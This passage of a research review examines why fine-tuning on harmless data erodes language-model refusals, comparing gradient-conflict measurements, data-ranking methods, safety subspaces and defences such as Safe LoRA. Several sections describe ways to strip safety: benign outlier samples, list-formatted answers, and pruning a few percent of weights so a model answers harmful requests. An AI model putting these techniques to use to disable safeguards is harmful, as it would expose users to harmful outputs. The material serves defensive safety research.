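Chen and colleagues did compare safety data with harmless data, but they measured a different kind of rank. They flattened each example's gradient into a row, stacked the rows into a matrix and applied SVD. This shows how similar the examples' gradients are to one another, rather than how simple each gradient is. Gradients for refusing harmful requests were concentrated in a few directions, while those for answering harmless requests were more spread out. This could be partly because refusals use similar wording and helpful answers to different questions don't. They also found that pairing a harmless request with a refusal brings its gradient closer to the safety gradient, which again suggests that wording plays a part.

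To test whether one refusal can represent many, *Safety at One Shot* compares the gradient on a single example with the average over a set of 256 harmful instructions paired with refusals. Its similarity score is

overlap = ‖UᵀŪ‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

Here U and Ū hold the output directions of the single gradient and the average gradient, k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of directions in each, and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. The score is 1 if the smaller set of directions lies within the space spanned by the larger set, and 0 if the two sets are at right angles. Three general-purpose refusals scored between 0.75 and 0.88 on the two Llama models and between 0.89 and 0.94 on Mistral and Qwen.

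Unlike a cosine, this overlap would not change if one of the gradients were reversed, and it does not depend on the singular values or the input directions. It does depend on how many directions one keeps. In a layer with 4,096 outputs, two random sets of 20 directions overlap by about 0.005 on average. If one set has 3,000 directions instead, the average is 0.73, so a score of 0.85 would be fairly ordinary, though it would be remarkable for two sets of 20.

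The paper also describes the main safety directions as nearly opposite to the harmful gradients. An overlap score has no sign, so it can't show whether directions are opposed. Yi and colleagues' cosine of −0.16 is evidence that whole gradients are not nearly opposite, though a few directions within them could still be strongly opposed.

Retraining gives better evidence that one refusal carries a general signal. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an attack success rate of 95.2%. Training for ten passes on a single example, in which the model refuses to explain how to bypass security checks, reduced the rate to zero. Some refusals on narrower subjects worked less well, leaving the rate at 16.4% for one about malware and 15.2% for one about tailored financial advice. Training on one general refusal also returned Mistral and Qwen to about their original level of safety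 or slightly better.

Scores on general benchmarks hardly changed, but these benchmarks wouldn't show whether the model had started refusing harmless questions that sound risky. Each of the ten passes used a different gradient, so the experiment doesn't show that the first gradient alone points in the right direction. But if the gradients from different refusals point in mostly the same direction, a small set of refusals is enough to estimate the safety gradient fairly well, and most of the noise in a measured cosine would come from the task data.

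### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The choice of task probably doesn't explain the difference between Yi and Gao, since both seem to have used SST2. It could still affect the cosine, because harmless tasks vary a lot in how much they weaken refusals. In *Safety at One Shot*, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct began with an attack success rate of 1.5%. Fine-tuning on maths problems raised this to 7.6%, compared with 18.5% for database queries and 30.9% for summaries of chat conversations. The order was the same for Mistral and Qwen. If gradient conflict causes this weakening, the cosine should generally be most negative for summaries and least negative for maths.

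The safety loss is a more likely reason. At the start of fine-tuning, a KL loss that compares the model with its original version is zero and has zero gradient, so there is no angle to measure. One task step moves the model away from the original. If that changes its replies to harmful requests, another small step in the same direction will usually change them further and raise the KL loss again. The cosine is then negative for almost any task, harmless or not. Gao and colleagues' loss has a different bias. A well-trained model already refuses most harmful requests under normal conditions, so most of the safety gradient may come from the condition with disabled neurons. A conflict with that part of the gradient doesn't necessarily mean that the task weakens ordinary refusals.

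The angle also depends on the task loss. With harmless training data, *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) reports a cosine between the task and refusal gradients of 0.009 under ordinary supervised fine-tuning and −0.135 under preference training, in which a model learns to favour one answer over another. The second figure is close to what Yi and colleagues measured on entirely harmful data, so knowing that the training data is harmless is not enough to predict the angle.

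The stage of training could also explain a lot. Gao and colleagues' basic objective adds the task loss and the safety loss, and training on such a sum can make gradients conflict even if they started at right angles. A negative cosine late in such a run therefore doesn't show that the task gradient conflicted with the safety gradient at the start, which is what matters to someone about to fine-tune on the task alone. For data that was 25% harmful, Yi and colleagues found a negative cosine throughout training, so the stage didn't affect the sign in that case.

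Results can also depend on which layers researchers include. The cosine for a whole model is a weighted average of the cosines for its layers, and layers where both gradients are long get the most weight. A strong conflict in a few layers with short gradients could therefore have little effect on the whole-model cosine. For this reason, *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) measures conflict separately for each attention head, a small unit within a layer. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compares gradients from two sets of code examples using only the final attention projection. It then subtracts each column's mean from the cosines in that column, which creates negative numbers even if every original cosine was positive.

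LoRA is a weaker explanation, because Yi and Gao both used it. LoRA adds two small matrices to each layer, usually starting one at zero and the other at random values. At the first step, only the zero matrix receives a gradient, which is the layer's full gradient multiplied by the random matrix. This multiplication roughly preserves angles on average, so early cosines should be similar with LoRA and with full fine-tuning of the same layers. They could differ more later in training.

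The safety loss and the stage of training therefore seem the most likely sources of a real difference, but the main alternative explanation is noise. One could test this by saving a single model before fine-tuning and at several later points, then measuring the cosine for each safety loss on the same batches.

### How large −0.16 is

A rank-8 LoRA on a model the size of Gemma-3-4B trains a few million weights. Two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.0005 in magnitude, so −0.16 is roughly 300 times as large as chance would produce, and 0.02 is about 40 times as large. But random directions are a weak baseline. If real gradients behaved as though they had only 40 independent entries, a cosine of ±0.16 would be typical by chance.

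The trend is more convincing than any single value. The cosine fell at each of the four increases in harmful data, which would have a 1 in 120 chance of happening if the five values were in random order. But Yi and colleagues give no error bars, so readers cannot reliably tell whether 0.02 differs from zero.

Because noise pulls measured cosines toward zero, the true ones are probably larger in size. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026), which is about directions in a model's internal activations, applies a standard correction that also works for gradients. One estimates the same gradient twice from separate batches and takes the cosine between the two estimates, here called ρ. The cosine without noise is then approximately

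measured cosine / √(ρ_task × ρ_safety)

If ρ were 0.3 for the task gradient and 0.8 for the safety gradient, a measured −0.16 would correspond to about −0.33, and a measured 0.02 to about 0.04. These values of ρ are invented, but a low ρ for the task gradient is plausible with batches of 10 and answers as short as SST2's labels.

A cosine of −0.16 has a moderate practical effect. If the two gradients are equally long, a small step on the harmful data raises the safety loss by 0.16 for each unit by which it lowers the loss on that data. The conflicting part makes up only 2.6% of the harmful-data gradient's squared length, so a step without it would still lower that loss about 97% as fast. The true effect on safety could be several times larger or smaller, because Yi and colleagues don't report the gradients' lengths.

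### What a comparable measurement would report

To make results comparable, researchers would need to name the model and training step, publish the safety and task examples, and say which parts of the answers are used to compute each loss. They should report gradient lengths as well as cosines, both for each layer and for the whole model. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), a useful example from outside safety research, measures gradient interference in two Llama models every 1,000 steps, with separate figures for the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer.

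Reports should also state whether they averaged before or after taking the cosine. Ji (2026), in *When Does Training on Downscaled Images Yield the Same Gradients?*, notes that the average of many cosines differs from the cosine of the average gradient, which is closer to what training follows. If half the examples have long gradients with a cosine of 0.1 and half have short ones with a cosine of −0.1, the average cosine is zero, but the average gradient has a positive cosine. Ji also corrects for the bias from a limited number of samples and judges the results against a margin fixed in advance. For safety gradients, each measurement should include repeated batches at the same weights, with error bars, and a comparison between the safety gradient and gradients from unrelated harmless text.

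Numerical precision can also affect the measured angles. *More Bits Won't Fix It* (2026) compared Gemma-4-12B gradients computed with 16-bit and 32-bit numbers on five image prompts. In the lowest 12 layers, the cosines between the two versions of the same gradient ranged from −0.20 to 0.37, when they should have been close to 1. In a related test that added tiny amounts of noise, gradients on short text prompts were much more stable, with cosines of at least 0.95 in 33 runs. This problem therefore probably doesn't affect measurements on short refusals, but researchers can check by computing a few gradients at both precisions.

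## Whether low-conflict training data preserves safety

If fine-tuning weakens refusals because its gradients oppose the safety gradient, then training only on examples that don't oppose it should leave refusals mostly intact. Selecting data this way can therefore test whether conflict causes the damage, which measuring the angles between gradients can't do alone. Guo and colleagues reject conflict as the main cause because refusals collapsed even after training on examples ranked as low-conflict. However, the two rankings they borrowed don't measure conflict with the safety gradient.

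### Two ways to rank harmless examples

He and colleagues score each harmless example by its gradient's inner product with the average harmful gradient, minus its inner product with the average safety gradient. They compute the gradients from only the first ten tokens of each answer, since the opening words usually determine whether a model refuses.

Ranking by the harmful gradient alone is unreliable. It failed to sort Alpaca, and it ranked Dolly, a set of about 15,000 instructions and answers written by Databricks employees, roughly backwards. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 top-ranked Dolly examples gave an attack success rate of 4.9%, compared with 47.9% for the 100 bottom-ranked examples. When both gradients were used for the ranking, the rates were 53.3% and 17.5%, respectively.

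Testing whether low-scoring data preserves safety requires comparing it with random data. On Alpaca, the 100 lowest-scoring examples preserved safety better than random ones (3.8% against 13.0%). The same was true on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems (19.4% against 41.0%), and the model's maths accuracy was only slightly lower (19.2% against 21.0%). On Dolly, the lowest-scoring examples did worse than random ones (17.5% against 8.2%), although results varied a lot between runs. Two of the three datasets therefore support the conflict explanation.

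The high-scoring examples included many lists and maths problems. He et al. took 100 random Alpaca examples and rewrote the answers as lists, which raised the attack success rate from 13.0% to 55.5%. Gradients on list examples had a cosine of 0.05 with the harmful gradient, compared with about −0.04 for random examples, as the conflict explanation would predict. But there may be a simpler explanation, that a model that learns to begin its answers with "1." is less likely to begin them with "I cannot", whatever the request.

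Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, look for outliers instead. Their starting point is the inner product of an example's gradient with itself, which is just its squared length. More than 90% of the top examples by this measure had very short answers, and models trained on them gave harmful but very brief replies. To correct for this, Guan and colleagues used the score

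log(|g|² + 1) + log(n + 1)

where n is the number of tokens in the answer. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 top Alpaca examples raised its average on Qi's five-point harmfulness scale from 1.18 to 3.47, about the same as training on 100 examples chosen by He's method (3.52) or on 100 openly harmful ones (3.55). Random examples left it at 1.13. Guan's score uses no harmful or safe examples and ignores the gradient's direction, so one can find very damaging data without measuring conflict at all.

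### What happened with low-conflict examples

Guo and colleagues used both methods to choose 100 Alpaca examples from the bottom of the ranking. They fine-tuned all the weights of three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: the standard model and two they had first trained on extra safety examples. Attack success rates were as follows.

| Version of the model | Before fine-tuning | Random examples | Lowest by first ranking | Lowest by second ranking |
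|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.2% | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| About 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

The first ranking, which Guo and colleagues credit to He, reduced the damage by about a third in the first two versions and by a seventh in the last. The second, from Guan, helped less, and in the last version its low-ranked examples did more harm than random ones. Guo and colleagues nevertheless write that the second ranking shows the same overall trend. They also report a second set of rates for what appears to be the same training on 100 random examples, and these differ from those in the table by up to four points. Chance could therefore explain part of the smaller gaps between random and low-ranked data, but probably not the gaps of more than 20 points.

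These rates are very high for data that should be safe if conflict alone determined safety. But Guo's version of the first ranking uses only the harmful gradient, which is the version that failed for He and colleagues. With that version, their lowest-ranked Alpaca examples gave 53.1% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, within Guo's range of 52.7% to 54.6%. An example's gradient can be unlike the harmful gradient and still oppose the safety gradient. Guan's ranking doesn't measure direction, so its lowest-ranked examples aren't low-conflict in any direct sense.

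Both rankings also use gradients from before training. Guo's runs took about 25 steps, and an example that was harmless at the first step may conflict with the safety gradient by the tenth. Guo and colleagues say that high-conflict examples did comparable damage, but they publish no rates for them, so it is hard to tell how well either ranking separated the data. Their experiment shows that removing a few outliers isn't enough to protect refusals in this setup, but it doesn't rule out conflict as the main cause of the damage.

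### A weak link in the last layers

Guo and colleagues have a different explanation. They think that safety training mostly teaches the last layers to turn an internal recognition of harm into a refusal, and that fine-tuning disrupts this final stage while leaving the recognition intact. Part of their evidence comes from the Fisher information matrix, which says how strongly a small weight change in each direction alters the model's outputs. For each weight matrix, they estimate it as

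F ≈ (1/N) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ

where gᵢ is the gradient of the log-probability of the target answer to request i. The largest eigenvalue of F is the curvature in the most sensitive direction. They computed it for refusals of 100 harmful requests and, as a comparison, for correct answers to 100 science questions. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the largest eigenvalue in one matrix of the last layer had risen 11.2 times for refusals and only 1.2 times for science. For refusals, it had fallen in the middle layers.

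That difference may be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause. The estimate uses the gradient on a fixed target answer, and this gradient gets larger as the answer becomes less likely. If a single weight controls refusal through a logistic function, and p is the probability of refusing, the gradient of log p is 1 − p. A drop in p from 0.95 to 0.5 then makes the gradient ten times larger and the estimated F a hundred times larger, whatever caused the drop. This wouldn't explain why the rise is concentrated in the last layers, but it makes the comparison with science less informative, because the model kept most of its science accuracy.

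There is better evidence that the information needed for refusing survives fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues decoded the model's internal state at each layer into scores for possible next words. After fine-tuning, the scores for refusal words still rose in the middle and late layers, but the scores for compliant words rose further. Adding "I'm sorry" to the start of the reply, with no further training, cut the attack success rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version with 256 extra safety examples and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with 10,000. Training on ten safety examples brought the rate to zero, and after fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples, 50 safety examples were enough to do the same.

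Copying the last layer's activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. This is weak evidence that the damage was in the last layer, because hardly any computation happens between that layer and the choice of the next word. Copying its output would restore most of the preference even if the damage had occurred in an earlier layer.

Quick recovery is also compatible with conflict. If a few task steps push the weights against the safety gradient, a few steps on refusals could push them back. The recovery experiments therefore show that fine-tuning doesn't erase what the model needs in order to refuse, but they don't show what disrupted its refusals.

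### How much comes from harsh training

Guo's full-weight runs damaged much more than the models' refusals. The table below gives results for the standard versions of two models. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing would score 25%.

| Training on Alpaca | Llama-3.1-8B: attack success | Llama-3.1-8B: MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B: attack success | Qwen2.5-7B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
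| None | 6.2% | 68.6% | 7.3% | 74.3% |
| 100 examples, all weights | 75.4% | 55.0% | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4% | 68.2% | 4.5% | 74.2% |
| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2% | 28.0% | 57.9% | 50.6% |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8% | 65.3% | 9.1% | 71.7% |

Training Llama on 100 harmless examples lowered its MMLU score by almost 14 points. A developer who wanted a useful model would not keep this one, and such aggressive training might break refusals regardless of the examples used. With LoRA, training on the same number of examples left both models slightly safer than before.

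General damage isn't the whole explanation, though. Qwen lost fewer than five points on MMLU when its attack success rate rose to 63.6%, and with 5,000 examples and LoRA, Llama lost only about three points while its rate rose to 44.8%. The LoRA runs may also have taught the models less about Alpaca's tasks, but this is hard to check because Alpaca has no standard test of success.

Guan, Guo and He all trained in batches of 20 for five passes with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, at least for their main Llama models. With these settings, training on 100 random Alpaca examples did little harm to Llama-2-7B-Chat but removed most of the refusals from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If the training itself does that much damage, a test of low-conflict data has little chance of finding an effect.

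Milder training weakened safety less in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 3,000 random Dolly examples for three passes, with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, raised the attack success rate from 3.2% to 9.8%. Guo and colleagues report 66.9% for the same model after only 100 Dolly examples. The two groups used different harmful requests, which may account for some of this gap.

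Selection also made a clear difference in the milder setting. The 3,000 examples with the longest gradients gave 15.1%, and those closest to the median length gave 4.9%. Bach and colleagues found that the longest gradients tend to come from tasks with very short answers, where the model would normally have written much more. They also checked whether these gradients point back towards the model's weights before safety training, and found a small difference from medium-length gradients in the last layer and none in the middle layers. These experiments therefore give much stronger evidence that a gradient's length predicts damage than that its direction does.

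In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) mainly object that the training lacks a real goal. They argue that researchers should choose a task with checkable answers, tune the training settings for accuracy as a practitioner would, and only then measure safety. They did this with LoRA on four models and four tasks. Safety usually worsened in the first one or two passes through the data and then recovered, for reasons they don't yet know. The most accurate version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on GSM8K got 68.5% of the maths problems right, up from 45.9%, while its share of harmful replies rose only from 5.1% to 6.9%. Training on He's 100 random GSM8K examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's maths accuracy by less than three points and its attack success rate by 41 points.

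Measurement can go wrong in other ways. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions, and it then often answered harmful requests with a single letter. The automated judge marked many of these replies as unsafe, and the measured share of harmful replies rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. In another case, fine-tuning seemed to make a model safer or less safe depending on which harmful requests were used to test it.

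A stronger version of Guo's experiment would rank examples by their inner product with the safety gradient and update the ranking during training. It would also tune the settings for a real task and compare random and low-conflict data at the same task accuracy.

### Changing the safety data instead

Low-conflict examples differ from random ones in topic, length and format as well as in their gradients. One way to avoid this confound is to keep the task data fixed and vary the earlier safety training. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 base model on ordinary conversations plus 5,000 safety examples. They chose safety examples that were either as similar or as dissimilar as possible to the later task, judging similarity by the model's internal activations.

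Before fine-tuning, both versions gave harmful replies to about 7% of harmful requests. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the share was 44.7% with similar safety data and 39.7% with dissimilar data. For chat summarisation, the figures were 39.0% and 35.7%. The largest gap was 10.3 points, in a 13-billion-parameter model. The amount of safety data mattered more in the smaller model, since using all of the roughly 7,700 available examples reduced the Alpaca figure to 32.3%.

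This is some evidence that overlap between safety data and task data makes refusals easier to lose. But two examples can have similar activations without their gradients conflicting. A weight matrix's gradient depends on both the incoming activations and the backpropagated error, so examples with similar activations can push the weights in the same direction or in opposite directions.

Hsiung and colleagues also found that training on 100 Alpaca examples from a single cluster of list questions led to more harmful replies (56.3%) than training on the 100 examples whose activations were closest to harmful data (40.7%). This is probably because similar examples have similar gradients, which add up over a run instead of partly cancelling. A narrow dataset could then move the weights far from where safety training left them, even if no single example conflicts strongly with refusals.

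### Filtering a full training set

Gradient direction still seems useful for deciding what to remove from a large dataset. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public collection for training chat models, by how closely their gradients matched those of unsafe replies. They saved computation by using only gradients from the network's last four blocks and compressing them. They removed the top-scoring 20% of examples. Training Qwen, Llama and Olmo models on the rest reduced the success of GCG, an attack that adds optimised text to harmful requests, by up to 22%, with little loss of capability. This worked better than filtering with He's method or with a language model as judge.

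*DataShield* (2026), which describes another filtering method, argues that gradient-based selection is noisy because gradients have so many dimensions. Noise matters less when removing a fifth of a large dataset, since many wrongly ranked examples make little difference to the total, but picking the 100 safest examples out of some 50,000, as Guo and colleagues did, requires the ranking to be accurate at its safest extreme.

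## Whether harmful and benign weight updates can be separated

A gradient describes one small step. A fine-tuning run takes many steps, and their sum is the weight update, the difference between the weights after training and before. Several defences assume that safety behaviour sits in a safety subspace, a small set of directions in weight space, so that a developer can protect it by filtering the finished update. Such a subspace would have to meet two conditions:

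1. Changes that affect safety, whether from safety training or from harmful fine-tuning, lie mostly inside it.
2. Changes from benign fine-tuning lie mostly outside it.

A filter misses much of the harm if the first condition fails, and removes useful learning along with the harm if the second fails. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for a subspace that meets both conditions in five open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, and found none. However, other researchers have isolated small sets of weights that refusals depend on, or have kept models safe by projecting the weight updates.

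### How to test a candidate subspace

Researchers usually look for safety directions in the difference between a chat model's weights and those of its base model. Ponkshe and colleagues computed this difference, called the alignment update, for Llama-3.2 1B, Llama-2 7B and three Qwen2.5 models. The update also contains everything else the chat model learned, such as following instructions, so they separately trained some base models on safe answers alone and used those updates too.

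For each weight matrix, singular value decomposition writes the alignment update D as

D = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The u's are output directions, the v's are input directions and the σ's are the singular values, largest first. The first k output directions form the columns of a matrix U, and they define the candidate subspace. The projection P = UUᵀ then splits any later update Δ into a part inside the subspace, PΔ, and a part outside it, Δ − PΔ. The energy-kept ratio is the share of the update's squared length that lies inside:

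energy kept = ‖PΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖²

For example, if the only candidate direction is (1, 0) and the update is the single column (3, 4), the inside part is (3, 0), the outside part is (0, 4), and the ratio is 9/25, or 0.36. For a random k-dimensional subspace, the ratio averages k/d, where d is the number of output dimensions.

To compare two updates, Ponkshe and colleagues find, for each one, the smallest set of output directions that holds a chosen share of its energy. They then compute the overlap between the two sets, using the same score that *Safety at One Shot* uses for gradients. The score runs from 0, when the sets are at right angles, to 1, when one set lies within the span of the other. For two random sets, the average score is the size of the larger set divided by d, the dimension of the output space.

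### What the top directions do

Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned each chat model on 20,000 maths problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful questions with harmful answers. They kept only the part of each update inside the candidate subspace, then measured the maths models' accuracy on GSM8K and the harmfully trained models' harmfulness on a scale of 1 to 5.

The update energy that the candidate subspace kept rose in proportion to its number of directions. The increase was the same for maths and harmful updates, and a random subspace of the same size kept just as much energy. The harmful updates therefore don't lie mostly inside the candidate subspace, so the first condition isn't met.

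The top directions had stronger effects than random ones. The table below, calculated from the published scores, shows how much of full fine-tuning's effect remained after keeping only a quarter of the directions. The random quarter comes from the alignment update's own directions.

| Model | Maths gain, top quarter | Maths gain, random quarter | Rise in harmfulness, top quarter | Rise in harmfulness, random quarter |
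|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 35% | 13% | 39% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 12% |
| Llama-2 7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 17% |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these are general-purpose directions, along which any training changes behaviour strongly. The two smallest models fit this conclusion well. In Qwen2.5 3B and Llama-2 7B, however, the advantage of the top directions over random ones was more than twice as large for harmfulness as for maths. This difference could reflect something specific to safety, but it could also be noise, because the tables have no error bars and one point of accuracy is a tenth of Llama-2's entire gain. In Qwen2.5 7B, keeping half of the directions instead of a quarter gave maths the larger advantage.

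The second experiment is closer to what a defence would face. The training data was 80% maths and 20% harmful, which produced a single update with both effects, and the experiment tested whether removing the top alignment directions would remove the harmful part. Usefulness and harmfulness fell together. Averaged over the five models, an update with half of its directions left kept about 37% of the maths gain and 38% of the rise in harmfulness, a trade-off similar to what a developer could get by training less. (The paper's text describes removing the top directions, but its table captions describe keeping them, so it is unclear which half was left.) According to Ponkshe and colleagues, removing the top directions reduced accuracy more than removing random ones did, and reduced harmfulness by about as much.

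Neither broken models nor blanket refusal explains these results. In the two Qwen models that Ponkshe and colleagues checked, MMLU accuracy stayed within about a point across all projections, and the models refused between 3% and 6% of harmless questions. Projecting one layer at a time, in ten layers of the smallest Qwen model, didn't separate the two effects either. Switching the safety training to direct preference optimisation also didn't separate them.

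### Overlap between updates and between activations

Even if the alignment update's top directions aren't specific to safety, some other set of directions might be, so Ponkshe and colleagues compared whole updates. If safety had its own subspace, safety training and harmful fine-tuning should both change it, in opposite ways, and their updates should overlap more with each other than with a maths update. All the overlaps were above chance, but the overlap between the alignment and harmful updates was not the largest in any layer of any model. In the chat models, the largest was between the maths and harmful updates.

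One possible reason, unrelated to safety, is that the maths and harmful updates start from the same chat model and use the same short training recipe, while the alignment update comes from a developer's much longer training of the base model. But this can't explain the results for the models that Ponkshe and colleagues trained only on safe answers. The maths and harmful runs shared a starting point there too, yet the largest overlap was between the maths update and the safety update.

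A different weakness of those models is that they weren't very safe. The safety-trained Llama-2 7B scored 3.54 for harmfulness, compared with 4.27 for the base model and 1.74 for Meta's chat model. An update that taught so little refusal may not contain much of a safety subspace.

The last experiment used activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt. Ponkshe and colleagues recorded them for 5,000 maths prompts and for 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful sets. The activations for the two harmful sets didn't consistently overlap more with each other than with those for maths, so harmful prompts had no subspace of their own.

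A model may still be able to tell harmful prompts from benign ones when their subspaces overlap completely. If every harmful prompt sits at +1 on some axis and every benign prompt at −1, the two groups span the same one-dimensional subspace and their overlap is 1, yet a threshold at zero separates them perfectly. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports that after harmful fine-tuning, a linear classifier trained on a safe model's activations still ranked a random harmful prompt above a random benign one with probability between 0.75 and 0.995. But base models with no safety training scored 0.91 to 0.94, nearly as high as their chat versions, so the information mostly comes from pretraining. These scores show that models represent harm, but they give little evidence about where safety training stored the decision to refuse.

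### Small sets of weights that refusals depend on

The best-known evidence that safety can be isolated is older. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, deleted parts of Llama-2 chat models to see which ones refusals need. They scored each weight w by

importance = |w × ∂L/∂w|

which estimates how much the loss L would change if the weight were zero. They computed this once with refusals of harmful requests and once with ordinary instructions, then selected weights that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary instructions. Deleting fewer than 3% of the weights in the 7-billion-parameter model made it answer nearly all harmful requests, while its average accuracy on six language tasks stayed above 50%, down from 58%. That loss is larger than it looks, since guessing would score about 37.5%.

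Wei and colleagues got a cleaner result from a similar experiment with directions. They found the main output directions for refusals and removed only the part at right angles to the main directions for ordinary instructions. In one case, this raised the attack success rate to 71% on plain requests and above 90% under two kinds of attack, and accuracy was still 58%.

Wei and colleagues had to exclude the weights needed for ordinary instructions before deleting those most important for refusals. Without that step, accuracy fell to about 35%, no better than guessing. Removing the single most important direction for refusals lowered it to 38%. The strongest safety directions were therefore also essential for general ability, and Ponkshe and colleagues later found much the same for weight updates.

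Identifying what refusals depend on is also different from predicting what fine-tuning will damage. Wei and colleagues froze the most safety-critical weights and fine-tuned the rest on Alpaca. With ten examples, freezing 48% of the weights lowered the attack success rate from 53% to 34%. With 100 examples, the rate was 94% whether or not those weights were frozen, and freezing 67% lowered it only to 89%. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes that bypass the old safety mechanism. Their training was unusually damaging, though. After fine-tuning the same model on 100 random Alpaca examples, He and colleagues measured an attack success rate of only 13.0%.

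Freezing worked better in a later study. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, fine-tuned a safety-tuned Llama-2 7B and measured the average success rate of four kinds of attack. The rate was 53.8% after ordinary fine-tuning, 34.0% with 10% of the weights frozen, 21.4% with 30% frozen, and 18.4% with 50% frozen. They then used singular value decomposition to find the main directions in each layer's inputs on harmful requests paired with refusals, and rewrote the layer's weight matrix in terms of those directions. Freezing the 10% of rewritten coefficients with the largest safety gradients gave a rate of 14.7%, lower than freezing half of the original weights.

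Freezing a fixed set of coefficients is a projection onto a fixed linear subspace, so the result from Kim and colleagues limits what one can conclude from Ponkshe's work. Subspaces built from the alignment update failed to separate safety from usefulness, but a subspace built from activations and safety gradients can still protect refusals. Such a subspace can be useful even if it contains more than safety information, as long as it leaves enough other directions for learning the task.

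### Safe LoRA and the size of the update

The defence that relies most directly on the alignment update is Safe LoRA, from Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*. It needs no safety data and no extra training. After an ordinary LoRA run, it multiplies the update Δ in selected layers by a matrix C built from the alignment update D. There are two versions:

exact: C = D(DᵀD)⁻¹Dᵀ

fast: C = DDᵀ / ‖D‖

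In each layer, Safe LoRA compares the weight update Δ with CΔ, its projection onto the alignment directions, and replaces Δ with CΔ only if their cosine similarity is below a threshold. Hsu and colleagues reason that an update far from the alignment directions is likely to be unsafe.

The algebra suggests a different explanation for why it works. If D is square and has full rank, the exact formula gives the identity matrix and changes nothing. Since the exact version restored safety in the experiments, either D must not have spanned every output direction or rounding errors must have affected the inverse. The fast version multiplies the part of the update along each output direction uᵢ by σᵢ²/‖D‖, so it isn't a true projection. These factors add up to ‖D‖. If ‖D‖ were 5, the average factor in a layer with 4,096 outputs would be about 0.001. Unless ‖D‖ is very large, the fast version therefore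 removes most of the update in the layers it changes.

Hsu and colleagues' first experiment fits this reading. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its harmfulness score from 1.058 to 4.66. Applying Safe LoRA to every LoRA layer brought that score down to 1.055 and the conversation-quality score to 6.34 out of 10, compared with 6.31 before fine-tuning. Both scores were then close to their original values, as one would expect if Safe LoRA had simply undone the fine-tuning.

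In a second, more convincing experiment, Hsu and colleagues mixed 100 harmful examples with 1,000 dialogues to summarise, and changed seven of the LoRA updates, about 11%. The attack success rate fell from 45.5% to 8.8%, while the summary score (word overlap with a reference summary) fell from 50.7% to 49.8%, still far above the 34% before fine-tuning. Most of the damage to safety seems to have depended on a few layers that mattered little for the task. This is a kind of separation, but by layer rather than by direction. Deleting those seven updates instead of changing them would test whether the alignment directions contribute anything beyond choosing the layers. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Safe LoRA had to change about 35% of the layers to halve the attack success rate, from 20.6% to 10.3%.

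Results outside the original paper are mixed. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared ordinary LoRA with Safe LoRA, choosing the most accurate version of each. For Llama-3.1-8B on maths problems, Safe LoRA cut harmful replies from 6.9% to 3.2% and lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. On science questions, it lowered the same model's accuracy from 74.1% to 69.9% and raised harmful replies from 3.6% to 6.7%. With Safe LoRA, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters was safer and more accurate on maths. Results should vary less for a method that reliably isolated safety. *CSULoRA* (2026) still builds its subspace from the alignment update, but it gradually weakens the parts of an update outside that subspace instead of discarding them.

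### Orthogonal to what?

The title of Yang, Zhang and colleagues' *AsFT* (2026) is short for "anchoring safety in fine-tuning". The method uses the alignment update during training. It adds a penalty to the task loss,

loss = task loss + λ‖Δ − CΔ‖²

where C is the exact projection from Safe LoRA and λ sets the strength. The penalty discourages movement orthogonal to the alignment update, which Yang and colleagues consider dangerous. Other defences allow exactly the movement that they call orthogonal.

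Yang and colleagues' main evidence is how far they could move a model's weights before it became unsafe. They could move Llama-2's weights 13 times as far along the alignment direction as along the direction of a harmful update, and those of Qwen-2 and Gemma-2 about 44 and 67 times as far. But a harmful update comes from training for harm, so its direction poorly represents orthogonal directions in general. As Yang and colleagues note, earlier research found that models stay safe after moderate moves in random directions, nearly all of which are almost orthogonal to the alignment update.

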